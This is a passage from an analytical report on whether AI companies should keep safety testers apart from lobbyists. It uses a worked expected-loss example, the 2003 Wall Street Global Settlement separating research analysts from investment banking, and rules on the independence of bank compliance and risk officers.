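One critic of this diagnosis, Nelson, argued that people should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. Nelson's caution has some force for AI companies, because a tester whose manager also lobbies is in a different position from an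 auditor whose client pays the bill, and the effect of the conflict of interest could be much larger or smaller.

### The case for combining the jobs

People with the strongest interests in a subject often know the most about it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and note that many people in and around the accounting industry used it to defend consulting, arguing that an auditor who has also advised a company understands its books better. By the same reasoning, lobbyists who work beside testers should describe models more accurately, and testers should hear sooner what a new law will require them to measure.

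Holmstrom and Milgrom's mathematics allows for one task to help with another. In the example of the two tasks, an hour on the measured task took half an hour from the other. If each hour instead added the equivalent of half an hour to the other task, the best bonus would rise from 10 to 14. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their analysis of job design leaves out such benefits, and that companies can't always separate tasks as neatly as the model assumes. So their results on dividing tasks do not count against combining two jobs that help each other. But it is hard to show that testing and lobbying do. Briefing an official may teach a tester which questions the public cares about, but it seems unlikely to make the tester much better at finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

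Sobel and Crawford's result also gives one reason to combine the jobs. If people tell each other more when they want the same things, testers and lobbyists who share a manager and goals should exchange fuller information than two departments that distrust each other. A separate safety team may hear about a planned launch late, or get an account that another department has made more favorable. Combining the jobs helps communication within the department, but the people who decide on releases or write laws may be outside it. Testers who share the lobbyists' goals may share fewer goals with the people who most need their findings.

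A company can get some of the benefit by letting a combined department advise but not decide. Deimen and Szalay (2017) modelled an expert who chooses what to learn before either giving advice or making the decision. An expert who makes the decision learns what is useful to the expert, but one who has to persuade someone else may choose to learn what is equally useful to both of them. When that happens, asking for advice works better than handing over the decision. Google has this arrangement if DeepMind's Launch Review forum still makes the final decision.

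Perhaps the most practical argument for combining the two jobs is that a senior executive might be able to keep a launch on hold when a junior safety manager would be overruled. A safety team needs someone who can tell the chief executive that a profitable launch has to wait, and a small independent team may have no one of that rank. The head of global affairs has that rank, and also has a reason to care about safety failures, since a public disaster would badly damage the company's standing with governments.

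The same executive could also drop a hold quietly, and the testers would have nobody else to turn to. It is unclear why the protector should be a lobbyist, since a general counsel or a chief risk officer (the executive who limits the losses a company could suffer) can have the same rank without running political campaigns. The argument supports giving enforcers a powerful manager, and it favours putting them under global affairs only if no other senior executive would take the job.

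### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how bias and lost information trade off. Suppose holding a safe model causes a loss of 10, releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 90, and correct decisions cause no loss. If the probability of danger is p, a release has an expected loss of 90p and a hold has an expected loss of 10(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.10, so a neutral enforcer holds any model whose probability of danger is above 0.10.

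If the manager making the decision is also lobbying for light regulation, the manager loses a further 20 from any hold, justified or not, because it undermines the claim that the company's safeguards are enough. The manager then compares 90p with 10(1 − p) + 20 and holds a model only when p is above 0.30. If the company is instead lobbying for strict rules and a hold helps its campaign by 5, the threshold falls to 0.05, and the manager holds some models that a neutral enforcer would release.

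Consider 100 possible releases of three kinds:

| Number of releases | Probability of danger | Expected cost of releasing each | Expected cost of holding each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 54 | 4 |

A neutral team that can tell the three kinds apart releases the 60 and holds the other 40, for expected losses of 108 + 240 + 40 = 388. A combined team with the same information and a threshold of 0.30 also releases the middle 30, which raises the total to 688. These totals count only needless holds and missed hazards, not political harm.

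The two teams disagree only about the middle group. On average, 24 of those 30 models would be harmless, so a manager who released one would usually appear to have been right. This makes the bias hard for outsiders, and perhaps the manager, to detect.

Next, suppose that separation leaves the safety team unable to tell one release from another, so it knows only the average probability of danger, which is 0.132. Since this is above 0.10, the team holds every release, and the expected loss is 868, compared with 688 for the combined team. Separation can therefore increase the expected loss, even though it removes the team's bias, if the team loses too much information.

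A real separate team would fall in between. If it can tell the releases apart in a share q of cases and holds the rest, its expected loss is 388q + 868(1 − q), or 868 − 480q. On these numbers, separation is worthwhile when q is above 0.375, because the expected loss is then below 688.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The comparison assumes that the combined team can always tell the releases apart, which works in that team's favor. If it could not, it would have to go by the average danger of 0.132, which is well below its threshold of 0.30, so it would release everything, for an expected loss of 1,188. If both teams could tell the releases apart in 70% of cases, the separate team's expected loss would be 532 and the combined team's would be 838. If the combined team could do so in fewer than 64% of cases, even a separate team that could never tell them apart would do better.

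This is relevant to Google, whose transferred testers expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Combining testers with lobbyists does not by itself bring the testers closer to the engineers. Separation from the lobbyists would push q below 0.375 only if much of the information got lost on the way. If each handover between people preserved the necessary information 90% of the time, that would take ten handovers.

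Because the example has only three kinds of release, the combined team's decisions change in sudden jumps as the political cost or benefit of a hold grows. If the cost to the manager were less than 10 per hold, the threshold would stay below 0.20, and the combined team would make the same decisions as the neutral one. It would then be at least as good as any separate team. If the cost were more than 50, the combined team would release all 100 models. For the company that lobbies for strict rules, the lower threshold of 0.05 changes nothing, because none of the releases has a probability of danger between 0.05 and 0.10. With a benefit of more than 8 per hold, however, the manager would hold everything. If the probabilities were spread smoothly, even a small bias would cause some errors.

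Having the lobbying manager report to a neutral forum that makes the decision makes no difference in this example. The manager describes the first two groups as safe and the third as dangerous, so the forum cannot tell the first two apart. Among the 90 "safe" releases, the average probability of danger is 0.08, so even a forum that fully understands the manager's bias lets them all go ahead, and the expected loss is again 688. If the first two groups had 45 releases each, the average would be 0.11, and the forum would hold everything, including many models that were almost certainly harmless.

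The stakes also have a large effect on the result. If the loss from a missed hazard were 900 instead of 90, a neutral team would hold all 100 releases even with perfect information, because a 2% chance of disaster would be too high. A separate team would therefore lose nothing by knowing less, and separation would be better at any value of q. But few companies would agree to hold every model, so the outcome would depend on whether the company overruled the team.

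The example assumes that a separate team's holds always survive. Suppose instead that executives sometimes overrule a neutral, perfectly informed separate team. If a share h of its holds survive, its expected loss is 1,188 − 800h, so it does better than a combined team whose holds always survive only if h is above 62.5%. This threshold quantifies the argument for a powerful protector, and it is harder to meet than the condition on information.

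The figures also depend on whose losses count. A shareholder might count a damaged lobbying campaign as a real loss. If every hold adds 20 to the total, the neutral informed team's total rises to 1,188 and the combined team's to 888, so the company would prefer the combined team. The case for separation therefore assumes that the political damage from a hold should not influence whether a model counts as safe enough to release. Members of the public have good reason to want that, because they bear much of the danger and gain little from the company's lobbying. Shareholders have less reason, unless they expect a missed hazard to hurt the company more than its managers assume.

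## What happened when Wall Street separated research from banking?

In 2003, US regulators made ten large investment banks separate the analysts who rate stocks from the bankers who sell services to the companies behind those stocks. Economists have since compared ratings from before and after the change to measure how much the separation altered analysts' judgements and what drawbacks it had.

### How banks paid their analysts

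A stock analyst at an investment bank studies listed companies and tells investors whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. The bank may also earn large fees from the same companies by advising on mergers or by underwriting, which means managing a sale of new shares or bonds. Companies that plan to sell shares care what analysts will write about them. In surveys of executives whose companies went public in the 1990s, about 75% said a bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst were key to their choice of lead underwriter, according to Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999).

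Part of an analyst's pay depended on reputation among investors, measured partly by an annual magazine poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. Another part depended on revenue, and analysts who helped win underwriting business typically received bonuses two to four times as large as other analysts' bonuses. This is close to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because a bank can count an underwriting fee within months, while a bad rating may take years to look bad, and even then the analyst can blame the market.

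Some of the pressure on analysts was explicit. In 1992 The Wall Street Journal quoted an internal Morgan Stanley memo stating the policy "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Three years later, the newspaper reported that Paine Webber had allegedly forced one of its top analysts to start covering Ivax, whose share price was falling and whose shares the firm had sold to its customers.

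### Evidence of bias before the reforms

A bank's analysts might have been optimistic for good reason, since a bank examines a company closely before taking it public and its analyst may know more than outsiders do. Michaely and Womack tried to determine whether better knowledge or bias explained the optimism. For 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, they found 214 buy recommendations made in the first year after the share sale. The lead underwriter's analyst had issued 112 of them, and analysts at other firms had issued 102. They then compared each stock's return with the return on companies of similar size. If the underwriters' analysts knew more, their picks should have done better than the other analysts' picks.

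In the year after a recommendation, stocks picked by the underwriter's analyst trailed similar-sized companies by 5.3% on average, while other analysts' picks beat those companies by 13.1%. The underwriters' picks had also been falling in the month before the recommendation, while the others had been rising, which fits the idea that banks used ratings to prop up weak stocks. At 12 of 14 leading brokers, buy ratings on companies that were not clients did better in the long run than buy ratings on clients, so the gap did not arise because some banks had poor analysts.

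The sample is small, covers only two years, and consists mostly of small companies. It also cannot show whether the analysts believed what they wrote. Michaely and Womack point out that the lead underwriter's analyst helps vet the company and market its shares, and so may want to justify the price afterwards. That would be the kind of unnoticed bias that Moore and colleagues describe in auditors.

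Investors seem to have discounted some of the underwriters' optimism. In the three days around a recommendation, the underwriters' picks rose by 2.7% and the others by 4.4%, although the gap could be due to chance. The gap over the following year was much larger, so investors did not discount the underwriters' ratings enough. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, found more reassuring evidence. They looked at all of a bank's services to companies, including merger advice, and at potential clients as well as existing ones. Analysts with larger conflicts gave more favourable ratings, but share prices and trading reacted in ways that suggested the market allowed for the bias.

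Both findings can be right if some investors discounted the ratings and others did not. *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), cites a study by De Franco, Lu and Vasvari of trading from the period when analysts at the sanctioned banks were allegedly issuing biased ratings. The study found signs that the ratings moved wealth from individual investors to institutions. Some economists still doubted that the conflicts had caused losses. In one private lawsuit, the judge found that the investors' lawyers had failed to link the losses to the bank's research.

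### From Merrill Lynch to the Global Settlement

The SEC examined analysts' conflicts in 1999 and gave Congress its preliminary findings in 2001, but New York State brought the case that changed the industry. Eliot Spitzer, the state's attorney general, began investigating Merrill Lynch and its internet analyst Henry Blodget in 2001. In April 2002, his office announced an enforcement action, citing evidence that Merrill's analysts had faced pressure to issue positive ratings to please banking clients. Merrill agreed that May to pay $100 million and separate its analysts from investment banking, according to *Massive Investment Banking Settlement*.

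The SEC later filed its own complaint, which NYU Law's *Defendant Name* summarises. The SEC alleged that Merrill's reports on two internet companies broke anti-fraud law, and that its reports on five others contradicted negative views the analysts had expressed in private. If so, these analysts knew their ratings were too high, so unconscious bias cannot explain what they did.

State and federal regulators then formed a task force to look at other banks. They alleged that bankers had evaluated analysts' performance and influenced their pay. They also alleged that bankers, in sales presentations that analysts took part in, had implied that potential clients would get favourable research if they hired the bank.

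The result was the Global Settlement, which the regulators completed on 28 April 2003. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), the ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, including $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in surrendered gains, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most, $400 million. The SEC accused three of the banks, including Merrill, of issuing fraudulent research. The banks neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

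Two star analysts, Blodget and Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, also settled. Their $19 million brought the total in penalties and surrendered gains to $894 million, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Deutsche Bank's US securities firm and Thomas Weisel Partners accepted substantially the same terms in 2004, which brought the number of sanctioned banks to twelve.

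### What the banks had to change

SEC's *Addendum A* contains the detailed terms. Most of them left the banks some room.

| Subject | What the bank had to do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | Keep research from reporting to or through banking | Give both heads the same manager, if that person had no direct responsibility for banking |
| Budget | Have senior managers outside banking set the research budget, without bankers' input or regard to banking revenue | Consider the results of the whole firm |
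| Pay | Keep bankers and banking revenue out of decisions on analysts' pay | Let analysts' pay rise with the results of the whole firm |
| Coverage | Keep bankers out of decisions about covering a particular company | Make decisions about whole categories, such as every company it had underwritten |
| Conversations | Route bankers' questions about deals through research managers, or have legal or compliance staff present | Let analysts and bankers talk freely about matters unrelated to research or banking |
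| Selling | Keep analysts out of pitches for banking business and out of road shows, the presentations that market a deal to investors | Have analysts advise colleagues on the pricing of a deal it had already won |
| Outside research | Offer customers research from at least three independent providers for five years | Continue to publish its own research |

The rule on reporting lines allowed a chief executive to supervise both research and banking, but an executive who directly ran the banking business could not supervise research. On the same principle, an executive who directly runs an AI company's lobbying would not be allowed to supervise its testers.

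Besides removing the banking bonus, the settlement required banks to base a significant part of a lead analyst's pay on the measurable quality and accuracy of their research. A bank could, for example, rank its analysts' ratings and forecasts against those of other firms, or ask investing customers to evaluate them. Managers had to write down the criteria in advance and record the reasons for each decision, and a board committee reviewed the process every year.

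The rules on conversations were meant to keep analysts useful to the bank. With a chaperone present, a banker could still ask an analyst whether a proposed deal had merit, but could not ask the analyst to suggest deals. A bank's commitment committee, which reviews proposed deals, could also ask analysts for their opinions. Bankers working on the deal could attend, but analysts had to have a chance to speak to the committee without them, so a sceptical analyst could warn the bank about a bad deal without confronting the people who wanted it.

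Several terms set up checks on the banks. A committee that excluded bankers reviewed rating changes, before publication when practicable. Staff had to report any attempt to influence research to benefit the banking business. Each bank also hired and paid an independent monitor, whom it could not dismiss without approval from SEC staff. The monitor could not take other work from the bank for three years after the monitoring ended.

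The banks had to publish their analysts' past ratings and forecasts every quarter. Customers also received the bank's rating alongside ratings from outside firms chosen by an independent consultant. The duty to supply outside research ended for most of the banks in July 2009.

### Rules for the rest of the industry

The settlement bound only the banks that signed it. As late as 2010, about 220 US firms did both investment banking and research, and most of them answered only to general rules. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which regulated their own members under SEC supervision, wrote many of these. The main changes came close together:

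- **May 2002:** The SEC approved NASD Rule 2711 and changes to NYSE Rule 472. They stopped bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, and stopped firms from paying analysts for specific deals.
- **July 2002:** Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 501 told regulators to adopt rules on analysts' conflicts of interest.
- **February 2003:** The SEC adopted Regulation Analyst Certification, known as Regulation AC. Analysts had to certify that a report reflected their personal views, and disclose any payment connected with those views.
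- **July 2003:** NASD and the NYSE carried out the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements. They barred analysts from banking pitches and barred firms from retaliating against an analyst for unfavourable research on a client.
- **April 2005:** They barred analysts from road shows.

These rules overlapped with the settlement but were weaker in some respects and stronger in others. For example, they did not require a chaperone for every conversation about a deal, but unlike the settlement, they prohibited retaliation and restricted analysts' personal trading.

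### Ratings became less favourable

At one point in 2000, analysts at investment banks and brokers had 35 buy recommendations outstanding for every sell, but by June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. These figures come from a 2006 study by Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman, which GAO reviewed. After NASD Rule 2711 took effect, buy ratings fell more sharply at the banks in the settlement than elsewhere.

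The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* describes a study of 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokers on more than 12,000 companies. Buy ratings from the brokers who gave them least often earned 0.5 percentage points a month more than those from the brokers who gave them most often. Downgrades to hold or sell showed the reverse pattern. Those from brokers who often gave buy ratings were a better guide to returns than those from brokers who seldom did, by 0.46 points a month. Investors learn little from a rating that a broker gives to almost every company, as the theory of biased speakers would predict.

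GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Six examined whether ratings had become less optimistic, and five found that they had. The exception, a 2005 working paper by Leslie Boni, found that recommendations from analysts at the settlement banks became more optimistic, but it did not adjust for differences between analysts.

A fall in optimism could mean that banking had less influence or that analysts had become gloomier about every company. To distinguish between these explanations, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared affiliated analysts, whose brokers had recently underwritten a company's securities, with unaffiliated analysts, whose brokers had not. Between November 2000 and August 2002, affiliated analysts were more likely to rate the company a buy. Between September 2002 and December 2004, that difference largely disappeared,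 but affiliated analysts were still less willing to issue a hold or a sell. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and Kadan wrote that the rules had "partially achieved their goal".

### What caused the change

It is hard to know how much of this change the reforms caused. US technology shares peaked in March 2000 and fell until October 2002, and many companies that had looked promising in 1999 no longer did. Honest analysts would have downgraded them, as would biased analysts who wanted to avoid looking foolish. Buy ratings began a long decline in mid-2000, almost two years before the SEC approved the first of the new rules.

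Several other changes overlapped with the settlement. From October 2000, an SEC rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped companies from giving favoured analysts important news before the public, so analysts had less reason to keep executives happy. Newspapers covered the Merrill investigation heavily, so investors and analysts knew about the conflict before most of the reforms took effect. NASD and the NYSE also began requiring brokers to publish what share of their ratings were buys, holds and sells. A broker might have cut its buy ratings to make those figures look respectable.

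Many brokers also moved from five rating grades to three, so counts of each label from before and after are not quite comparable. If a broker replaced "strong buy", "buy" and a lukewarm "accumulate" with a single positive grade, some of its lukewarm ratings may have become holds without any analyst changing their mind.

Kadan and colleagues compared affiliated with unaffiliated analysts, which removes much of the market's effect because both groups experienced the same fall in share prices. The comparison cannot show which reform mattered, because the exchange rules and the settlement came at almost the same time. To separate their effects, researchers need banks that faced the general rules but not the settlement.

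Larocque's *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017) summarises a study of such banks, written with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller. They measured how far each rating was above or below the stock's median rating. If most analysts rate a company a hold and its banker's analyst rates it a buy, the buy counts as one step too generous. They then compared the ratings of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, at both sanctioned and other banks, from 1998 to 2009. They counted an analyst as affiliated if the bank had managed the company's share or bond sales or advised it on a merger.

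Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were too generous both at the twelve banks it sanctioned and at other large banks. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks but remained strong at the others, where affiliated analysts still gave more positive ratings and fewer negative ones. The change in rating scales did not explain this difference. Larocque and her colleagues concluded that the industry-wide rules had been largely ineffective at the large banks outside the settlement.

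The remaining bias at the sanctioned banks seemed to come from analysts hired before the settlement. Analysts hired later showed no bias, and by the end of the period the bias had disappeared. At the other banks, both older and newer hires were biased. Larocque suggests that the sanctioned banks changed their culture, hiring or training, which would mean that separation took years to have its full effect.

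This is probably the best evidence that the settlement worked, but it does not show that the separate reporting lines were responsible. The sanctioned banks also paid large penalties, hired monitors and were in the newspapers for months. Larocque and her colleagues themselves emphasise that biased research became more damaging for these banks. Most of the twelve, which regulators did not choose at random, were also among the country's most prominent banks and so had more to lose from a second scandal. A bank that adopted the same structure voluntarily, without having been investigated, might benefit less from it.

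*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2015) also accounted for market conditions, by comparing affiliated analysts in the United States with those in other countries around mergers and acquisitions. After the settlement, analysts' optimism in the 180 days surrounding a deal's announcement fell significantly more in the United States. The evidence was mixed for the 90 days before the announcement. The comparison helps to rule out a worldwide change in mood, but it cannot separate the settlement's effect from that of other American reforms.

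### What the reforms cost

Less biased ratings were not always more informative. Kadan and colleagues found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative, and the overall information in ratings declined. GAO's review included four studies of how investors reacted. Three found that changes in ratings were either no more informative after the reforms or less informative. The fourth found that the market reacted more strongly to buy and sell ratings after Rule 2711.

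Some of this decline may be a harmless result of greater honesty. When an analyst with 35 buys for every sell issues a sell, investors can assume that something is badly wrong. Once sells are common, each one surprises investors less. But a drop in total information is harder to explain this way, and suggests that analysts became less informed, diligent or skilled, as well as less biased.

The evidence on earnings forecasts is mixed. In one study that GAO reviewed, Guan, Lu and Wong found that investment bank analysts' forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' after the reforms. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found that forecasts had tended to be too high before the settlement and that this bias then shrank. Both results can be true, because forecasts can become less biased while their errors get larger. One study found that investors could make more money from analysts' ratings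 after the reforms, while two generally did not.

One possible reason is the loss of experienced people. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* cites research by Guan and colleagues which found that an exceptionally large number of "all-star" analysts, the winners of an annual magazine poll, left the profession after the settlement changed how banks could pay them. Banking fees had helped to pay for research, and some of the best-known analysts left when their bonuses ended.

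Independent research was not reliably better either. A 2007 study by Barber, Lehavy and Trueman compared investment banks with independent research firms. The independents' buy ratings earned almost 8 percentage points a year more than the banks', but the banks' hold and sell ratings did better by about 4.5 points a year. The banks' buy ratings lagged most in the falling market, when the banks were slow to downgrade companies that had recently sold shares. This is what we would expect if the banks' analysts had useful knowledge but were reluctant to deliver negative conclusions.

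Fewer companies now have analysts following them, and smaller companies have been affected most. In *Time to Move On*, Robert Cook, chief executive of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), cites a 2022 study by SEC staff that confirmed the trend. FINRA took over the regulatory work of NASD and the NYSE in 2007. Cook blames several factors for the decline, so it can't all be attributed to separation. Still, every rule that stops banking from paying for research gives banks less reason to follow small companies whose shares few people trade.

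Rules on how a bank pays its analysts also can do little about their hopes of working at another bank. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might later hire them. When a bank was a possible future employer, an analyst's first forecast of the year tended to be relatively optimistic and the last relatively pessimistic, which left the bank with a lower target to beat. This pattern became more pronounced after the settlement, and the analysts who showed it most were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

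Analysts also began to label some of their buy-rated stocks "top picks". *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?*, by Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, found that a portfolio of these stocks earned 17.6% a year more than expected. The new label restored some of the detail investors had lost with the three-grade scales, but conflicts of interest could influence it too. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports that the better recommendations helped institutions, while retail investors had a different experience.

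### Whether the banks complied

The independent monitors generally concluded that the banks had effective policies for following the settlement, though every monitor recommended improvements. Between 2005 and 2010, FINRA carried out 36 routine examinations that covered the settlement's terms and found problems in eight. Five concerned disclosures, such as a missing page number. The other three were structural, including a more serious failure at one bank, where the system that blocked electronic messages between research and banking did not work for nearly nine months.

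The record under the general rules looked worse. FINRA found deficiencies in 309 of 791 examinations, or 39%, and referred 38 of these for possible disciplinary action. Most of the deficiencies were minor, and most of the referrals concerned matters other than bankers' influence on research, such as analysts trading against their own recommendations. In the same years, three firms outside the settlement faced enforcement action for letting bankers influence analysts' pay.

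Regulators read these figures as a success. But examiners look at policies, records and emails, and a banker can pressure an analyst without putting anything in writing. Consumer and investor groups told GAO that analysts and bankers could talk outside the office. State regulators, academics and institutional investors pointed to bonuses tied to the whole firm's profits. An analyst paid this way still knows that a harsh rating might lose the bank a client. One consumer group said that only banning firms from doing both research and banking would remove the conflict. An official at a money management firm described research after the reforms as more independent "but not necessarily better".

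### Looser rules and the Toys "R" Us case

Regulators had planned for general rules to replace the settlement's terms. From October 2008, the SEC was expected to agree to further changes unless it thought them against the public interest. By 2009 the banks strongly believed that every remaining term should be removed. The SEC wanted to keep several, so the banks did not ask the court to remove them all.

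In March 2010, Judge William Pauley approved most of their request, according to the SEC's *Court Approves Modifications to Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2010). He removed terms that the exchange rules largely duplicated, including the settlement's bans on bankers' input into analysts' pay and on analysts soliciting banking business. He kept the physical separation of analysts and bankers, the limits on bankers' influence over research budgets and coverage, and the chaperones for conversations about deals.

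Pauley also refused to let bankers ask analysts about market and industry trends without a chaperone, a change the banks wanted and the SEC had not opposed. He called the change "contrary to the public interest", according to Justia's *S.E.C v. Bear, Stearns & Co* (2010). It would have been hard to enforce a distinction between general questions about an industry and questions about a client in it.

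Congress loosened the general rules in April 2012 with the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which was meant to help companies with annual revenue under $1 billion sell shares to the public. For these companies, the Act let analysts join bankers in meetings with management and let underwriters publish research sooner after a share sale. The banks in the settlement still had to follow the settlement's remaining terms, so the Act gave more new freedom to their smaller competitors.

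Two years later, a FINRA case showed that the old pressure was still strong. In December 2014, FINRA fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million over a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us. In 2010, the company and its private equity owners had invited the firms to compete for the business and asked their analysts to present separately, to see whether each analyst's valuation of the company matched the bankers'. FINRA found that the firms had used their analysts to solicit business and had offered favourable coverage. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the share sale never took place.

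The client applied the pressure. It had the same reason to want a friendly analyst as clients did in the 1990s, and no bank wanted to be the only one to refuse. Several of the firms had been through the Global Settlement, yet after about seven years of separate departments they still brought analysts into the competition for a client's business. FINRA caught the conduct, and a single case can't show how common it was, but this one does show that the bias measured in the 1998–2009 data could return.

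### The end of the settlement in 2025

In 2015, FINRA replaced NASD Rule 2711 with Rule 2241, which applies across the industry. As Cook describes the rule, bankers cannot supervise analysts, influence their pay or review draft research, and analysts cannot solicit banking business. Firms need information barriers and other safeguards to insulate analysts from banking, but they have some choice in how they design them and may use chaperones where they think it appropriate.

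The sanctioned banks relied on this rule when they asked in 2025 to end what remained of the settlement. They complained that compliance staff often had to sit in on harmless contacts, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). The SEC agreed to the change on 5 December, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). In its court filing, the SEC justified the change on the grounds that the settlement had always allowed for later changes and that Rule 2241 dealt with the same concerns.

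Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the banks' request on 16 December. The court record at NYU Law shows this for Merrill Lynch, and Cook confirms that the court approved the changes. The settlement's rules on separating research from banking therefore no longer bind the banks in 2026, but Rule 2241, Regulation AC and Sarbanes-Oxley still do.

Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected in The Wall Street Journal that the decision could corrupt analysts again, and particularly regretted the loss of the chaperones. Cook replied that the settlement covered only a few firms, while Rule 2241 also covers more than 250 others and is stricter in some ways, such as requiring firms to manage every material conflict that affects research, whether or not it involves banking. Cook has an interest in defending FINRA's rule, but a permanent set of special terms for twelve banks, several of which no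 longer exist, would have been an odd way to regulate an industry.

Cook's use of the enforcement record is less convincing. Cook argues that the settlement did not prevent improper solicitation at the banks it covered, apparently referring to the Toys "R" Us case. But Pauley had removed the settlement's ban on solicitation in March 2010, which left only the general rules against it. The firms broke those general rules, the kind regulators now rely on.

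Cook also notes that regulators brought none of their later research cases under the settlement. This could mean that its terms were redundant, or that the banks obeyed them. Larocque's results support the second explanation for the years up to 2009, when strong bias remained at other large banks that were subject only to the general rules. Rule 2241 came later and is broader than those rules, so it may work better. Researchers can now test this by checking whether affiliated analysts at the twelve banks again become more generous than their peers.

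## Do independent compliance and risk officers make banks safer?

Like AI companies, banks employ people to restrain their colleagues. Compliance officers check that the bank obeys the law and its own rules. Risk officers, usually led by a chief risk officer, measure and limit the losses the bank could suffer. Both are more like safety enforcers than stock analysts are, because their job is to stop or change decisions that would make money. Regulators have specified how independent these officers should be, and economists have studied whether banks with stronger risk officers lose less in a crisis.

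### What the rules require

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, writes guidance that national authorities apply to their own banks. According to its *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005), an independent compliance function has formal status, a head with overall responsibility, freedom from conflicts of interest, and access to the information and people it needs. Its staff can still work closely with the business, and may report to the manager of the unit they check as long as they also report to the head of compliance. When necessary, they can bypass their managers and report directly to the board.

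The Committee says the head of compliance should not have "direct business line responsibilities", which means running a part of the bank that serves customers. Lobbying is not a business line in this sense, so the rule could allow one executive to run both compliance and government relations. But the Committee also warns against any "real or potential conflict" between compliance work and a person's other duties, which might rule out that combination. It would prefer compliance staff to have no other duties, though it accepts that small banks may not manage this.

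The Committee objects to linking compliance officers' pay to the results of the business line they check, but generally accepts linking it to the results of the whole bank. An AI company that followed the same principle could give its testers shares, but not a bonus for defeating a bill.

The rules for chief risk officers are stricter. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010 and put more weight on risk governance. Under these principles, the board or its risk committee approves the chief risk officer's appointment and dismissal, according to *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary by the BIS, which hosts the Committee. In February 2026, the Committee published a draft consolidated version of its guidance, with comments due by June (Basel Committee, 2026).

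Under the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), the chief risk officer reports directly to the board or its risk committee and can meet it without executives present. A bank that removes the officer should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The Committee also rejects "dual hatting", in which another senior manager doubles as chief risk officer, except where a small bank cannot avoid it. An AI company that applied these rules to its chief safety enforcer could not put that person under the head of global affairs.

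Some chief risk officers sit on the committee that approves large loans, where they learn about the bank's exposures early. But an officer who has approved a loan may find it awkward to criticise that loan later, so some banks give the officer only a veto. An AI lab could similarly let its safety enforcers block a model without requiring them to endorse it.

In the European Union, the MiFID II rules make many of these principles law for investment firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) bars compliance staff from taking part in the activities they monitor and bars pay arrangements likely to compromise their objectivity. A firm is exempt from these two rules if it shows that they would be disproportionate for its size and business and that its compliance function still works.

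The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, adds that other business units may not "issue instructions or otherwise influence compliance staff". Its *Guidelines on MiFID II compliance function requirements* allow senior managers to reject an important recommendation from the compliance officer, but the officer should then record the disagreement in the compliance reports. Some member states also require firms to explain to the regulator why they replaced a compliance officer, because a replacement can be a sign of conflict between the officer and senior managers.

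American prosecutors are less prescriptive. When they investigate a company, they consider how well its compliance programme worked, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions they can ask. Some are about structure, such as where the compliance function sits, why the company put it there, and whether its head has other roles. Others are about practice, such as whether the company ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected, and whether it refused requests from those staff for money or people. The department still expects companies to have effective programmes under its March 2026 enforcement policy, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

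| Rules | Reporting line | Other duties | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee on compliance, 2005 | Senior management, with a right to go to the board | Preferably none, and no business line for the head | Bank tells the board and its supervisor why the head is leaving |
| Basel Committee on chief risk officers, 2026 draft | Board or its risk committee | No second executive job, where avoidable | Board or its risk committee approves; bank announces it |
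| EU law on investment firms | Management body, at least once a year and whenever there is a significant risk of a breach | No part in the activities they monitor | Management body decides |
| US Justice Department | No set rule; prosecutors ask about direct lines to the board | No set rule; prosecutors ask what other roles the head has | No set rule; prosecutors ask about staff turnover |

### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

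These rules barely cover lobbying. The closest related dispute is about the general counsel, a company's most senior lawyer, who may also oversee government relations. If compliance reports to an executive who, like Google's Kent Walker, runs both legal work and government relations, it shares a manager with the lobbyists.

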